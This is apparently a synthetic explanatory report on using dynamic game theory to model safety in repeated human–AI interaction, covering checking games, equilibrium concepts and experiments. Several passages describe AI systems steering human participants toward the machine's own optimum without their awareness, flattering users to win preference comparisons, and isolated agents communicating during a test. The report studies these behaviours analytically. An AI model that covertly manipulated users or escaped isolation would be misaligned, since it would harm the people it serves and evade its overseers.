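# Dynamic games as models of safety in repeated human–AI interaction

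## The game theory needed to describe repeated human–AI interaction

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A dynamic game models such decisions over time, with players who act more than once and can respond to what has already happened. Researchers in AI safety use dynamic games because people usually deal with an AI system repeatedly. For example, a programmer asks the same coding assistant for help every day and, after a month of good results, stops reading its code closely. The firm that supplies the assistant sees what its customers accept and decides how much testing to pay for. Each side adapts to the other, and the safety of the result depends on both.

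To write such a situation as a game, a modeller names the players, lists the actions open to each, and gives every player a payoff for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is by that player's own standard. The modeller also specifies what each player knows when it acts. A policy, or strategy, is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation the player can distinguish, so a player's information limits the policies it can have. For example, a user who cannot tell careful code from careless code cannot follow the rule "use the careful code and throw away the rest". A policy that involves chance, such as checking one output in eight at random, is a mixed strategy.

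A best response is a policy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the policies the others are following. When every player's policy is a best response to the others', the policies form a Nash equilibrium, and no player gains by changing its own policy alone. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that the players may randomise. The definition of equilibrium concerns only incentives and includes no condition about harm.

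### The checking game

The checking game is an example made for this report. A user receives an output from an AI system and can use it unchecked, check it first and reject it if it is careless, or not use it at all. The developer, the firm that builds and supplies the system, has already chosen to be careful or careless, and the user can find out which only by checking. Each cell below lists the user's payoff first and the developer's second.

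| User | Developer careful | Developer careless |
|---|---|---|
| Use unchecked | (4, 3.5) | (−0.8, 4) |
| Check first, reject careless output | (3.9, 3.5) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Do not use | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0) |

The numbers come from *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), which models users and developers adapting to each other over many rounds. In its main settings, a user gains 4 from a safe system, a developer gains 4 when a user adopts its system, and making the system safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5. An unsafe system multiplies the user's benefit by −0.2, giving −0.8. Each check reduces the user's payoff by 0.1, one of the values the paper tries for monitoring. The checking game omits the fine that the paper's model imposes on unsafe developers. It also lets the user check an output before relying on it, whereas users in the paper's model learn from earlier rounds.

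Care lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5 in every round. The developer recovers this only when the user checks, because a careless output then loses a sale worth 4. If the user checks with probability k, care changes the developer's expected payoff by 4k − 0.5, regardless of how the user divides the remaining rounds between unchecked use and refusal. The developer therefore prefers care when k is above 1/8 and carelessness when k is below it.

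If the developer is careless with probability q, the user gets 4 − 4.8q on average from unchecked use, 3.9 − 4q from checking, and 0 from refusal. Unchecked use is therefore best for the user when q is below 1/8, checking is best between 1/8 and 39/40, and refusal is best above 39/40.

The developer cannot always be careful in equilibrium, because the user would stop checking and the developer would then do better by being careless. There is, however, an equilibrium in which the developer is always careless. The user's best response is to refuse, and when the user refuses, the developer's payoff is 0.5 higher if it is careless than if it is careful. Both players get a payoff of 0. We call this the refusal equilibrium.

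That leaves the cases in which the developer randomises. It will do so only if care and carelessness pay the same, which requires the user to check exactly 1/8 of the time. The user, in turn, will split her rounds between checking and something else only if the two are equally good for her, and this happens at two values of q:

- In the spot-check equilibrium, the developer is careless 1/8 of the time. The user checks 1/8 of the time and otherwise uses the output unchecked. She gets 3.4 and the developer gets 3.5.
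- In the near-refusal equilibrium, the developer is careful only 1/40 of the time. The user checks 1/8 of the time and otherwise refuses. Both get 0 on average.

The game has no other equilibria. The spot-check equilibrium is the best of the three for both players, but it still isn't safe. In 7/8 × 1/8 of all rounds, or about 11%, the user relies on a careless output that nobody has checked. That may be tolerable for restaurant recommendations but not for drug doses, even though neither player wants to change its policy.

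This outcome is also Pareto inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one player better off and nobody worse off. If the developer were always careful and the user always trusting, the user would get 4 instead of 3.4 and the developer would still get 3.5. The standard example of Pareto inefficiency is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The textbook chapter *Game Theory* uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why races between AI developers can persist even when everyone sees the danger.

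Suppose the payoff the user loses by checking doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. In the new spot-check equilibrium, she checks exactly as often as before, because her rate of checking has to keep the developer indifferent between being careful and careless, and the developer's payoffs have not changed. The probability that the developer is careless doubles from 1/8 to 1/4, and the user's payoff falls to 2.8.

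### Which equilibrium, and whose interests

The same payoff table can give the user 3.4 in one equilibrium and nothing in another. The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which one the players will reach, which game theorists call the equilibrium selection problem. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers this a serious weakness of the classical theory and prefers to treat equilibria as resting points that people reach by adapting and can leave when conditions change. He applies this idea to the choice between delegating work to an AI system and verifying its output. Delegation can be sensible for each person alone, yet weaken the standards of knowledge everyone depends on when enough people do it without agreed standards for checking. His argument is theoretical and not fitted to data, but in any model with several equilibria, a safety claim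 that relies on the good one needs a reason to expect that players will reach it and stay there.

How much equilibrium selection matters depends on how far the players' interests agree. In a common-payoff game, the players all receive the same payoff as each other in any given outcome. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. All other games are general-sum, including most real dealings between a user and a firm. The checking game is general-sum because the user and developer both prefer use of a careful output to no use at all, but disagree about who should do the work of making sure the output is careful. Nash pointed out that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the players the same expected payoffs, so it hardly matters which one they reach. Other games lack this guarantee, including common-payoff games, where two players with identical aims can still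 settle into a convention that is worse for both than another available one.

The zero-sum case also matters in AI because several methods for training language models set up a contest between two versions of a model. Both answer the same prompt, and each is scored by the probability that people would prefer its answer. In their survey of this work, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that in the basic form of the contest, the equilibrium model wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. The value of this guarantee depends on the quality of the comparisons. If people tend to prefer answers that flatter them, a flattering model can satisfy it.

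### From one round to many

Everything so far describes a single round, which game theorists call the stage game. In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game repeatedly and can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, adds a state, which is a feature of the situation that affects payoffs and changes from round to round in response to the players' actions. For the programmer, the state might be how well she can still judge code without help. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper with the first general dynamic model of a game.

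Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, define a stochastic game by six things: the number of players, the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and actions, the payoffs, and a discount factor. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and says how much a payoff in the next round counts against the same payoff now. The value V of being in state s, for a player with payoff r, satisfies

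V(s) = expected value of [ r + δ · V(s′) ],

where s′ is the state in the next round. In words, a situation is worth what it pays today plus the discounted worth of where it leads. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3.4 in every round for ever is worth 3.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 34. A repeated game is the special case with only one state, and if δ is also 0 the future drops out and the one-round game is back.

A one-round analysis leaves out the second term of that equation. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that an assistant's answer is worth 1 to the programmer today but, because it does her thinking for her, takes 0.2 off what she gets in each later round. An evaluator who scores the answer by itself records a gain of 1, and an inspector who looks at any single later round sees nothing that counts as an incident. With δ at 0.9, the later losses add up to 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 1.8, so the answer leaves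 her worse off. With δ at 0.8, they add up to only 0.8, so the answer is worth having.

Harm can also build up because policies change, even when no state does. A user who has seen a run of good outputs checks less, and a developer that notices can cut its spending on safety. Bashir and colleagues criticize earlier models of AI governance for treating trust as a one-off decision to adopt a system. They define trust as relying on the other player while checking less often. This definition only makes sense in a repeated game, because in a single round the user has no record on which to base a decision to check less.

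*Socioduality* (2026) cites evidence of such build-up from Glickman and Sharot (2025), who found that people adopted an AI system's biased judgements and that repeated interaction amplified the bias. It treats this as direct support for the view that earlier replies carry forward into later thinking. Evidence from chatbots is more mixed. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, mainly scores the reply to a user's first message, but its makers also collected 229 real conversations in which the first violation came after a clean opening exchange, so a test of first replies would have passed them all. Because the makers selected the conversations for this pattern, they show that late violations occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), safety scores dropped significantly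 after the second turn, though only for models deliberately steered towards harmful behaviour. The ordinary comparison model kept high scores throughout.

Harms that take months to develop have so far been the subject of more argument than measurement. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, argues that safety assessments focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents, and so overlook harms that accumulate through daily use, such as the slow weakening of independent judgement under constant reassurance. It proposes these as mechanisms to investigate without assuming that repeated use is harmful, which seems the right level of confidence for now.

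A model of repeated interaction also needs to let the players' roles change. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) gives an example with an autonomous car and a simulated human driver. The standard approach treats their interaction as a Stackelberg game, in which the leader (the car) commits first and the follower (the human) responds. Over repeated encounters, the simulated driver began to move first, which the fixed-role model could not account for.

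### Credible threats and the role of the state

When players can respond to past behaviour, they can make threats, and a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would not carry out. Suppose the checking game is repeated and the user learns after each round whether the output was careless. Her policy is to use outputs unchecked until one is careless, and to refuse all outputs after that. The developer's policy is to be careful in every round, whatever has happened. If the developer cares enough about future sales, these policies form a Nash equilibrium, since the developer is never careless and the user never has to carry out her threat. But if the developer were careless once, she would have to refuse careful outputs worth 4 to her in every round to carry out the threat, so she would not do it. Subgame perfection rules out such equilibria by requiring that the policies form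 a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. The user's threat becomes credible if the developer's policy is instead to be careless in every round after a first careless output, because refusing is then her best response.

Markov perfect equilibrium is stricter. Each player's policy may depend only on the current state, and the policies must be best responses to one another in every state. Deng and colleagues list two advantages, which are that past play matters only through the state it has produced and that threats nobody would carry out are ruled out automatically. The concept also gives modellers something definite to compute, although Deng and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium belongs to the same class of hard problems as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-round game. Nobody knows a fast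 general method for that class. A drawback is that the modeller's choice of state determines which threats are possible. The repeated checking game has a single state, so Markov policies cannot react to earlier play, and the only Markov perfect equilibria are the three one-round equilibria, each repeated in every round. If the state also records whether the developer has ever been caught, the user can again threaten to leave.

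## Choosing the players, the information and the time scale

A modeller makes six choices before solving a game between people and AI: what the state is, who the second player is, how the human responds, what each side knows, how long a round lasts, and whether safety is a payoff or a constraint. A poor choice usually shows only later, when people or firms do something the model can't represent, because it rarely makes the mathematics fail.

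### The second player

The second player can be the AI system, its developer or an imagined adversary. The AI system is the natural choice for questions about behaviour within a task, because it picks the actions and can respond to the user from one message to the next. The developer is usually better for questions about incentives, since it pays for testing, loses sales and decides what the next version will be like. An imagined adversary, who does whatever hurts the user most, suits cases where nobody can be sure of the other side's aims. But assuming an adversary can lead to too much caution. In the checking game, an adversary would always be careless, so the user would refuse every output and get 0.

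Suppose a modeller picks the AI system as the other player and gives it a fixed 1/16 chance of being careless, because a trained system doesn't change when somebody checks it. The user's best policy is then never to check, which earns her 3.7 per round on average, against 3.65 for checking. But a developer that notices the lack of checks can save 0.5 per round by making the next version careless, and the user then gets −0.8 per round. The fixed 1/16 chance therefore fits the data only until that version is released.

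Sometimes the strategic players are different from the people who make the visible moves. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) considers large populations who act on advice from a few language model providers, and treats the providers as the players. Each provider's payoff is the average payoff of the people it advises, which is plausible if providers train their models on users' approval. The model also assumes that people never change provider. If they could, providers would have another reason to please them, and the payoff function would have to include keeping customers.

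Two-player games are the most common set-up in game-theoretic work on alignment, according to Cai and colleagues. This set-up can leave out important communication between AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated during a test. A model with one human and one AI system could not have predicted this, whatever payoffs the modeller chose.

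### How the human responds

The simplest way to model the human is as a fixed responder, who reacts to a given output in the same way regardless of how the system will use the reaction. Modellers can estimate this behaviour from past data, and the assumption may be good enough for someone who uses a system once. A learner changes with experience. In *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), the user's next prompt depends on all earlier prompts and replies, so one bad early answer can affect the rest of the conversation. The paper cites evidence that people reword their prompts to get better results and use language models less after seeing them make mistakes. A strategist also looks ahead and chooses her behaviour partly to influence what the system will learn from it.

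*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows how much depends on this choice. It models a user and a platform, such as a video service, as players in a repeated game. In each round the platform makes a proposition, such as a recommendation, and the user responds, for example by clicking on it or ignoring it. Before the first round, the platform commits to an algorithm and a finite set of user models, its hypotheses about how the user behaves. After each response, it uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the user models under which that response was more likely. The user knows all this when she chooses her policy.

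A naive user does whatever pays best in the current round, so she behaves the same way under every algorithm. A strategic user works out what the platform will come to believe about her under each policy she could adopt, and picks the policy with the best long-run payoff. If the platform's belief could settle in several places, she assumes the worst of them. Her payoff is

expected value of U − λ · (distance between her behaviour and naive behaviour),

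where U is what she gets from each round and λ is the effort of not acting naturally. Cen and colleagues use the long-run payoff instead of a discounted sum because they think users care about how a platform uses their data more than when. A platform therefore can't stop the strategic behaviour in their model by waiting before it uses new data.

In their main example, a film service has three models of a user, in which she clicks only on horror, only on comedy, or on anything. The catalogue here is invented and has ten films of each kind, of which the user likes eight horror films and two comedies. The platform gets 1 for every click, while the user gets 1 for clicking on a film she likes and −1 for one she dislikes. A naive user clicks on everything she likes. Her clicks on comedies rule out the horror-only model, so the platform concludes that she clicks on anything and shows her both kinds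 equally, and she clicks on half of what she sees. A strategic user ignores the two comedies, gets a feed of horror, and clicks on 80% of it. This raises each player's payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 per round.

Strategic users help at first by giving the platform a signal that its crude user models would otherwise miss. Cen and colleagues prove that, under a fixed algorithm, the platform does at least as well with a strategic user as with a naive one if the platform and the user have identical payoffs. The same holds in some cases where their payoffs only partly agree, including this one.

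The platform's data now suggest that she never likes comedies, which becomes a problem when it wants to change its algorithm. Suppose it considers a filter that makes toxic films a hundred times less likely to appear, and that the filter covers all the horror films and the eight comedies she dislikes. The platform also shows a random film about once in a thousand rounds. Based on its data, it would predict that the filter would slightly reduce clicks, because the remaining two comedies would turn up more often. In fact, she would switch to clicking only on comedies, and the two she likes would make up about 96% of her feed. A platform that relied on its forecast would therefore reject a safety filter that makes both players better off.

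Cen and colleagues prove that when users are strategic, a platform's forecast of a new algorithm's effects can be badly wrong even if the platform can describe any user almost exactly and the new algorithm is very close to the old one. Adding user models can even lower the platform's payoff, because a more accurate model may expose a user's pretence and push her into behaviour that is worse for both her and the platform. If users are naive, a platform with sufficiently detailed user models can forecast these effects as accurately as it likes, provided the algorithm treats similar users similarly.

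Cen and colleagues therefore recommend algorithms that give users no reason to pretend. They suggest offering several algorithms to choose from and making it easy to give feedback. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy (kappa-trustworthy) if a user gains nothing in the long run from being strategic and a naive user's long-run payoff is at least κ. Without the minimum payoff, a service that recommended only videos everybody dislikes would qualify, since being strategic wouldn't help its users. Trust here means that the user needn't guard her clicks, whereas in the checking game it means checking less. This aim is narrower than safety because κ applies only to the user's own payoff, so a trustworthy algorithm could still recommend material that harms other people.

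Some real users change their behaviour according to how they think an algorithm works. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a custom music player and varied what they said about its algorithm. Participants who were told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that it mainly used listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from people who didn't, which makes it less likely that participants were only trying to please the experimenters. Nearly half said that they act strategically on real platforms, so it would be wrong to assume that either all users or none do. The experiment suggests a practical test for modellers. If users behave differently when only the description of the algorithm changes, a model should not treat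 their responses as fixed.

### What each side knows

Cen and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong assumption that users fully know the platform's algorithm. Assuming that the platform knows users' strategies can be reasonable. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), in which the user commits first and the algorithm responds, makes this assumption because the platform has so much data on its users. That justification doesn't apply to a machine that has only just started interacting with a user.

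Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems*, model that case. Both players want to keep the human's costs down, but only she knows how much she dislikes risk. This private fact is her type, θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible type and updates it from what she does. In their taxi example, a self-driving car chooses a route for a passenger whose cost is

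mean cost of the route + θ · variance of the cost.

With two routes and two possible types, the costs are as follows, and lower is better.

| Route | Mean | Variance | Cost if θ = 0.01 | Cost if θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 30 | 400 | 34 | 50 |
| Steady | 35 | 100 | 36 | 40 |

Without instructions, the car drives for the average type. If it assigns both types equal probability, it uses θ = 0.03 and takes the steady route. The passenger can override it, but each override lowers her payoff, and the size of that loss determines how much the car can learn about her type. A bold passenger (θ = 0.01) gains 2 from the risky route, so she overrides the car if the loss is less than 2. The override reveals her type, and the car needs no further instructions. With a loss that small, a passenger who doesn't override must be the cautious type, so the car learns her type in that case too.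 If the loss is 3, neither type overrides and the car learns nothing.

To solve the game, Capponi and colleagues imagine a coordinator who writes one plan for the machine and one for each type of human. They prove that the coordinator's best plans form an equilibrium. When neither side is sensitive to risk, the model reduces to an assistance game, in which the human and the AI share a payoff function that only the human knows. They also ran a simulation with three types and measured regret, which is how much worse the car did than one that knows the passenger's type from the start. Regret was lowest when the passenger could override the car, higher when the car drove for the average type without overrides, and highest when the car ignored risk. The simulation involved no real passengers, and they would find the equilibrium hard to play because each has to know what the car currently believes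 about her.

A mistake about information can be hard for the machine to correct. Under Bayes' rule, a type that starts with probability zero stays at zero. If the car's list of types doesn't include anyone like the real passenger, she may keep overriding the car without it ever learning what she wants. Repeated corrections that don't improve later behaviour are a sign that the modeller has left out a type.

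### What carries over between rounds

For the programmer and her coding assistant, at least four things can last from one round to the next. The code she has accepted is part of the state of the world. Her estimate of how often the assistant is careless is a belief. The developer's public record is its reputation, and her routine of accepting code without reading it is a habit. Including everything takes a lot of computation, since ten levels for each of the four already give the model 10,000 states. A modeller should therefore keep only what could change the answer. Reputation matters, for instance, when the question is whether the threat of losing customers can keep a developer careful.

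Beliefs and habits are easy to confuse because both can make a user check less after a run of good outputs. When she then hears that the new version is less reliable, she checks more straight away if only her beliefs carry over, but she may keep checking as little as before if she has formed a habit. A model without habits will therefore overestimate how much a warning helps.

Some evidence suggests that people carry over more from one interaction to the next than the AI system does. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some of the models personalised their advice using earlier conversations or survey answers, and others did not. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure, not from personalisation. A dynamic game in which only the AI system's memory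 carries over would leave out these changes. Five days is too short to show which of them last.

Cai and colleagues distinguish adapting to another player's repeated strategies from adapting to changes in human values. Adapting to changes in values requires a different kind of model because the payoff function can change.

### The length of a round

A round can be a chat turn, a session or a model release. The right length depends on what each player can change and when. A user can change her mind after every reply, but a developer may have to wait until the next release to change how carefully it trains a model. *When Both Sides Adapt* allows users to adapt both within a conversation and from one conversation to the next, and a game with a single time scale can't fully describe both kinds of adaptation.

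The checking game shows how large the effect can be. So far, the developer has chosen care or carelessness separately for each output. Suppose instead that it chooses once per release, that each release produces 1,000 outputs, and that checking the first output reveals the quality of them all. The user can then reject a whole careless release after a single check. She needs to check the first output of only one release in eight to keep the developer indifferent between care and carelessness. The developer must be careless in only one release in 8,000 to keep her indifferent between checking and not checking, because a single check now protects her from 1,000 bad outputs. Carelessness has fallen from 1/8 to 1/8,000, although the payoffs per output haven't changed. If quality actually varies from one output to the next, this result is dangerously reassuring, because careless outputs will keep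 turning up in releases that passed the first check.

The discount factor must also match the length of the round. If a developer has δ = 0.9 per release and releases every 90 days, a modeller who switches to daily rounds should raise δ to about 0.9988. Keeping it at 0.9 would make sales 90 days away worth less than a ten-thousandth of sales today, so the developer would seem not to care about losing customers.

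### Safety as a payoff or a constraint

A modeller can subtract harm from a player's payoff or require that certain outcomes never happen. Putting harm in the payoff allows trade-offs, which is sensible when the harm is small and people can recover from it. In a game, though, a heavier penalty may have less effect than expected. Let L be the user's loss from relying on a careless output, which has been 0.8 until now. In the spot-check equilibrium, the developer is careless with probability 0.1/L and the user leaves 7/8 of outputs unchecked. Her expected loss from careless outputs is 7/8 × 0.1/L × L = 0.0875 per round, whatever L is, because a harm that is ten times worse happens a tenth as often.

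Now suppose a rule forbids the user to rely on unchecked output, so she can only check or refuse. If she always checks, the developer's best response is always to be careful, and if the developer is always careful, checking is better for her than refusing. Always checking and always being careful therefore form a new equilibrium, in which nobody uses a careless output. The user gets 3.9, up from 3.4 when she was free to skip checks. The rule helps because she would otherwise be tempted to stop checking once the developer had become reliable. However, the refusal equilibrium remains, and somebody has to enforce the rule.

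Constraints can also be too strict. If the developer is ever careless, and checks miss even one careless output in a million, the user can guarantee never relying on a careless output only by refusing every output. If a model's solution is always to refuse, its constraint may be one that no useful system could meet.

Capponi and colleagues' framework allows positions in between. The machine can minimise the average cost over human types, try to serve a chosen share of them well, or minimise the cost to the worst-served type. Suppose one taxi passenger in ten is cautious. To minimise the average cost, the car takes the risky route, which raises a cautious passenger's cost from 40 to 50 unless she overrides it. If the car instead protects the worst-served type, it takes the steady route, and each bold passenger who doesn't override it has a cost of 36 rather than 34.

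## Choosing an equilibrium concept: who leads and who adapts

In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's policy as given. But in many interactions between people and AI systems, one side can commit to a policy before the other chooses. Suppose the user in the checking game sets her software to randomly check slightly more than one output in eight, and the developer knows that she won't change the setting. The developer's best response is to always be careful. The user then gets about 3.99 per round, compared with 3.4 in the spot-check equilibrium, and never relies on a careless output.

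If the developer commits first instead, it does best by being careless 1/8 of the time, the most the user will accept without checking. Its payoff rises from 3.5 to 3.56. The user still gets 3.4, but she now relies on a careless output in 12.5% of rounds, up from about 11%. The payoff table is the same in both cases, so the difference in safety comes entirely from who commits.

### What each concept assumes

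Let h be the human's action and m the machine's, and let c_H(h, m) and c_M(h, m) be their costs, so that lower numbers are better. The actions h* and m* form a Nash equilibrium if

h* minimises c_H(h, m*), and m* minimises c_M(h*, m).

This suits players who act at the same time. Neither can commit, and neither allows for the other's reaction.

The two commitments in the checking game lead to Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to an action (there, a rate of checking or of carelessness) and a follower responds. When the human leads,

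h* minimises c_H(h, R(h)), where R(h) is the m that minimises c_M(h, m).

The leader has to foresee the follower's response and stick to her action afterwards, which is hard for a user who is tempted to skip checks once the developer is reliable.

In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a policy that says how it will respond to whatever the follower does. Sales commissions work like this. The employer fixes a rate, and the salesperson then decides how hard to work. If the machine leads with the policy m = π(h), the human's best response r(π) is the h that minimises c_H(h, π(h)), and

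π* minimises c_M(h, π(h)), with h = r(π).

This requires the strongest ability to commit, since the leader must keep to its policy even when another action would serve it better once the follower has moved.

A consistent conjectural variations equilibrium has no leader. Each player has a conjecture, which is a belief about how the other would react if it changed its own action slightly. Let L_M be the amount by which the machine's action changes when the human's rises by one unit, and L_H the reverse. Then

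h* minimises c_H(h, m* + L_M(h − h*)), and m* minimises c_M(h* + L_H(m − m*), m).

The conjectures are consistent if L_M and L_H equal the slopes of the policies the players actually follow. Neither side needs to commit, but each has to see enough of the other's behaviour to learn how it reacts. If both players expect no reaction and neither reacts, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

### One game with several outcomes

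Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a game in which these concepts predict different outcomes. The costs are

c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

c_M = m²/2 − hm + h².

The human's cost reaches its minimum of zero when h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's reaches its minimum, also zero, when both actions are 0. The game is general-sum, and each player's ideal point requires a particular action from the other.

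Holding one action fixed and minimising over the other gives the human's best response, h = m/3 − 2/15, and the machine's, m = h. Both hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium.

If the human leads, she knows that the machine will match her action, so she can substitute m = h into her own cost. The cost becomes 2h²/5 − 4h/25 + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2. She chooses a higher action than at the Nash equilibrium because the machine's action will rise with hers, and she benefits from a higher m.

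For the reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, suppose the machine follows the policy m = Lh and chooses the slope L to make h = 0 the human's best response. Near that point, a small increase in h raises her cost by 2/15 of the increase, while a small increase in m lowers it by 22/75 of the increase. If the machine raises m by 5/11 for each unit of h, the two effects cancel, so she does best to stay at 0 and the machine reaches its ideal point. This works only because the human cares about m at that point; otherwise, no slope could compensate her for moving away from the action she prefers.

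Consistent conjectures require both slopes to be correct at once. Given L_H, the machine's best policy has slope (1 − 2L_H)/(1 − L_H), and given L_M, the human's has slope (7L_M − 5)/(5L_M − 15). Substituting one into the other gives 2L_M² + L_M − 5 = 0. This equation has two solutions, and Chasnov and colleagues' procedure leads to L_M ≈ 1.35, with L_H ≈ −0.54.

The table shows the resulting costs, calculated from the two formulas. It also includes a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the machine, for comparison.

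| Equilibrium | Human's action | Machine's action | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, machine leads | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Stackelberg, human leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The machine cuts its cost only from 0.020 to 0.016 by committing to an action, but to zero by committing to a policy. The Nash equilibrium is the worst of the five for the human, so she is better off when either side leads.

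### Three experiments with people

Chasnov and colleagues tested these predictions in three online experiments, each with a different group of 20 participants. A participant moved a cursor from side to side to set h, and a bar on the screen showed her current cost. She was told to keep the bar as small as possible. She couldn't see the machine's action and wasn't told the formula for her cost. In the first experiment, the program sometimes reversed left and right to stop participants from memorising good positions.

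The first experiment varied the machine's speed. Sixty times a second, the machine changed its action to

new m = m − α(m − h),

which is a step of gradient descent, meaning a small move in the direction that lowers its cost fastest. At a speed of α = 0.003, it closes about a sixth of the gap between m and h in a second. At α = 1 it matches the human immediately. Each participant met seven speeds twice, in random order, in trials of 40 seconds.

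As the machine got faster, play moved from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the human leads. At the slowest setting, participants' actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash prediction (P = 0.20). At the fastest, they differed significantly from Nash but not from Stackelberg (P = 0.49). The faster player therefore became the follower, and its speed helped the human. Participants could lead without knowing it, since they only had to notice which cursor positions ended up making the bar small.

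If participants had also followed the gradient of their own cost with m held fixed, changing the machine's speed would not have moved the resting point. They must therefore have responded to the full effect of their actions, including the machine's reaction. At the slowest setting, however, α was 0, so the machine stayed at its Nash action of −0.2. That setting shows that people can find the best response to a constant action, but not that two adapting players find the Nash equilibrium together.

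In the second experiment, the machine modelled the human's policy. It began by matching her action and ran trials in pairs, adding a small constant to its action in one trial of each pair. Ten times, it estimated L_H by comparing how far h and m moved, then adopted the policy that would be best if that estimate was right.

The final slopes of both players' policies differed significantly from the Stackelberg values but not from the consistent ones (P = 0.31 for the human's). Participants' final actions differed significantly from both equilibria, and the test statistics imply that on average they had moved about two-thirds of the way from the Stackelberg equilibrium to the predicted consistent one. The machine's estimates of the human's slope did not differ significantly from the theoretical values at any stage.

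Despite its better model of the human, the machine ends up with more than double its starting cost at the predicted equilibrium, while the human's cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060. The machine correctly estimated how she would react to a shift in its action but ignored how she would react to a change in its policy. It expected her to lower h if it raised m, so it adopted a steeper policy. That policy gave her more m for each unit of h, and she raised h instead.

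The third experiment removed this blind spot. The machine again ran trials in pairs, but this time it changed the slope of its policy between them and recorded its own cost in each. It then adjusted the slope in the direction that had lowered its cost:

new L = L − 2 × (change in the machine's cost) / (change in L).

After ten such steps, play had moved most of the way from the human-led Stackelberg point to the machine's ideal point. The final actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the machine's optimum (P = 0.07 for the human's action and 0.06 for the machine's), and the machine's final cost was not significantly above its minimum (P = 0.07). The final slopes still differed significantly from the predicted ones (P = 0.01), so the machine hadn't quite finished adjusting its policy.

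A non-significant test shows only that the data are compatible with the prediction, and the human's final action was still 0.7 standard deviations away from it, a sizeable gap. The statistics imply that participants had gone about four-fifths of the way. Chasnov and colleagues give 19 degrees of freedom for every test, which fits 20 people, but dividing the t-statistics by the effect sizes implies only about ten data points in the third experiment. With so few, the test could easily miss a real shortfall. There is strong evidence that the machine steered people towards its optimum, but weaker evidence that it got them all the way there.

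Chasnov and colleagues found that the machine still brought play to its optimum when it began by ignoring the human's action instead of matching it, and when they moved that optimum to other points on a small grid. All three experiments also showed the same pattern with non-quadratic costs.

### Responding well and still being steered

The third experiment matters for safety because the participants did nothing wrong. Given the machine's policy, each was close to her lowest possible cost. But the machine's choice of policy determined which action was best for her. A test of whether users act sensibly given a system's behavior would miss this steering. To detect it, an evaluator has to compare the outcome with what would have happened under a different policy.

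Whether the machine's optimum is good or bad for the human depends on the outcome it is compared with. Her cost there is 0.096, which is higher than the 0.080 she would get from a machine that matched her but lower than the 0.144 she would get at Nash. Chasnov and colleagues are right that the machine gained at the human's expense in this experiment, because play started at the Stackelberg point, but a company could truthfully say that its system leaves users better off than one that never adapts. Pareto efficiency doesn't settle the question. The machine's optimum is Pareto efficient, because any other outcome would raise the machine's cost, while the human-led outcome that she prefers is not Pareto efficient.

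The machine also reached its goal without estimating the human's cost function. It only had to respond to her actions, try slightly different policies, and measure its own cost. Rules that stop developers from profiling what users want would therefore not prevent this kind of steering. Limits on which measures a system may optimise, or on experiments with its policy, would address it more directly. Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, warns that highly capable AI systems may discover ways to influence people without their knowledge.

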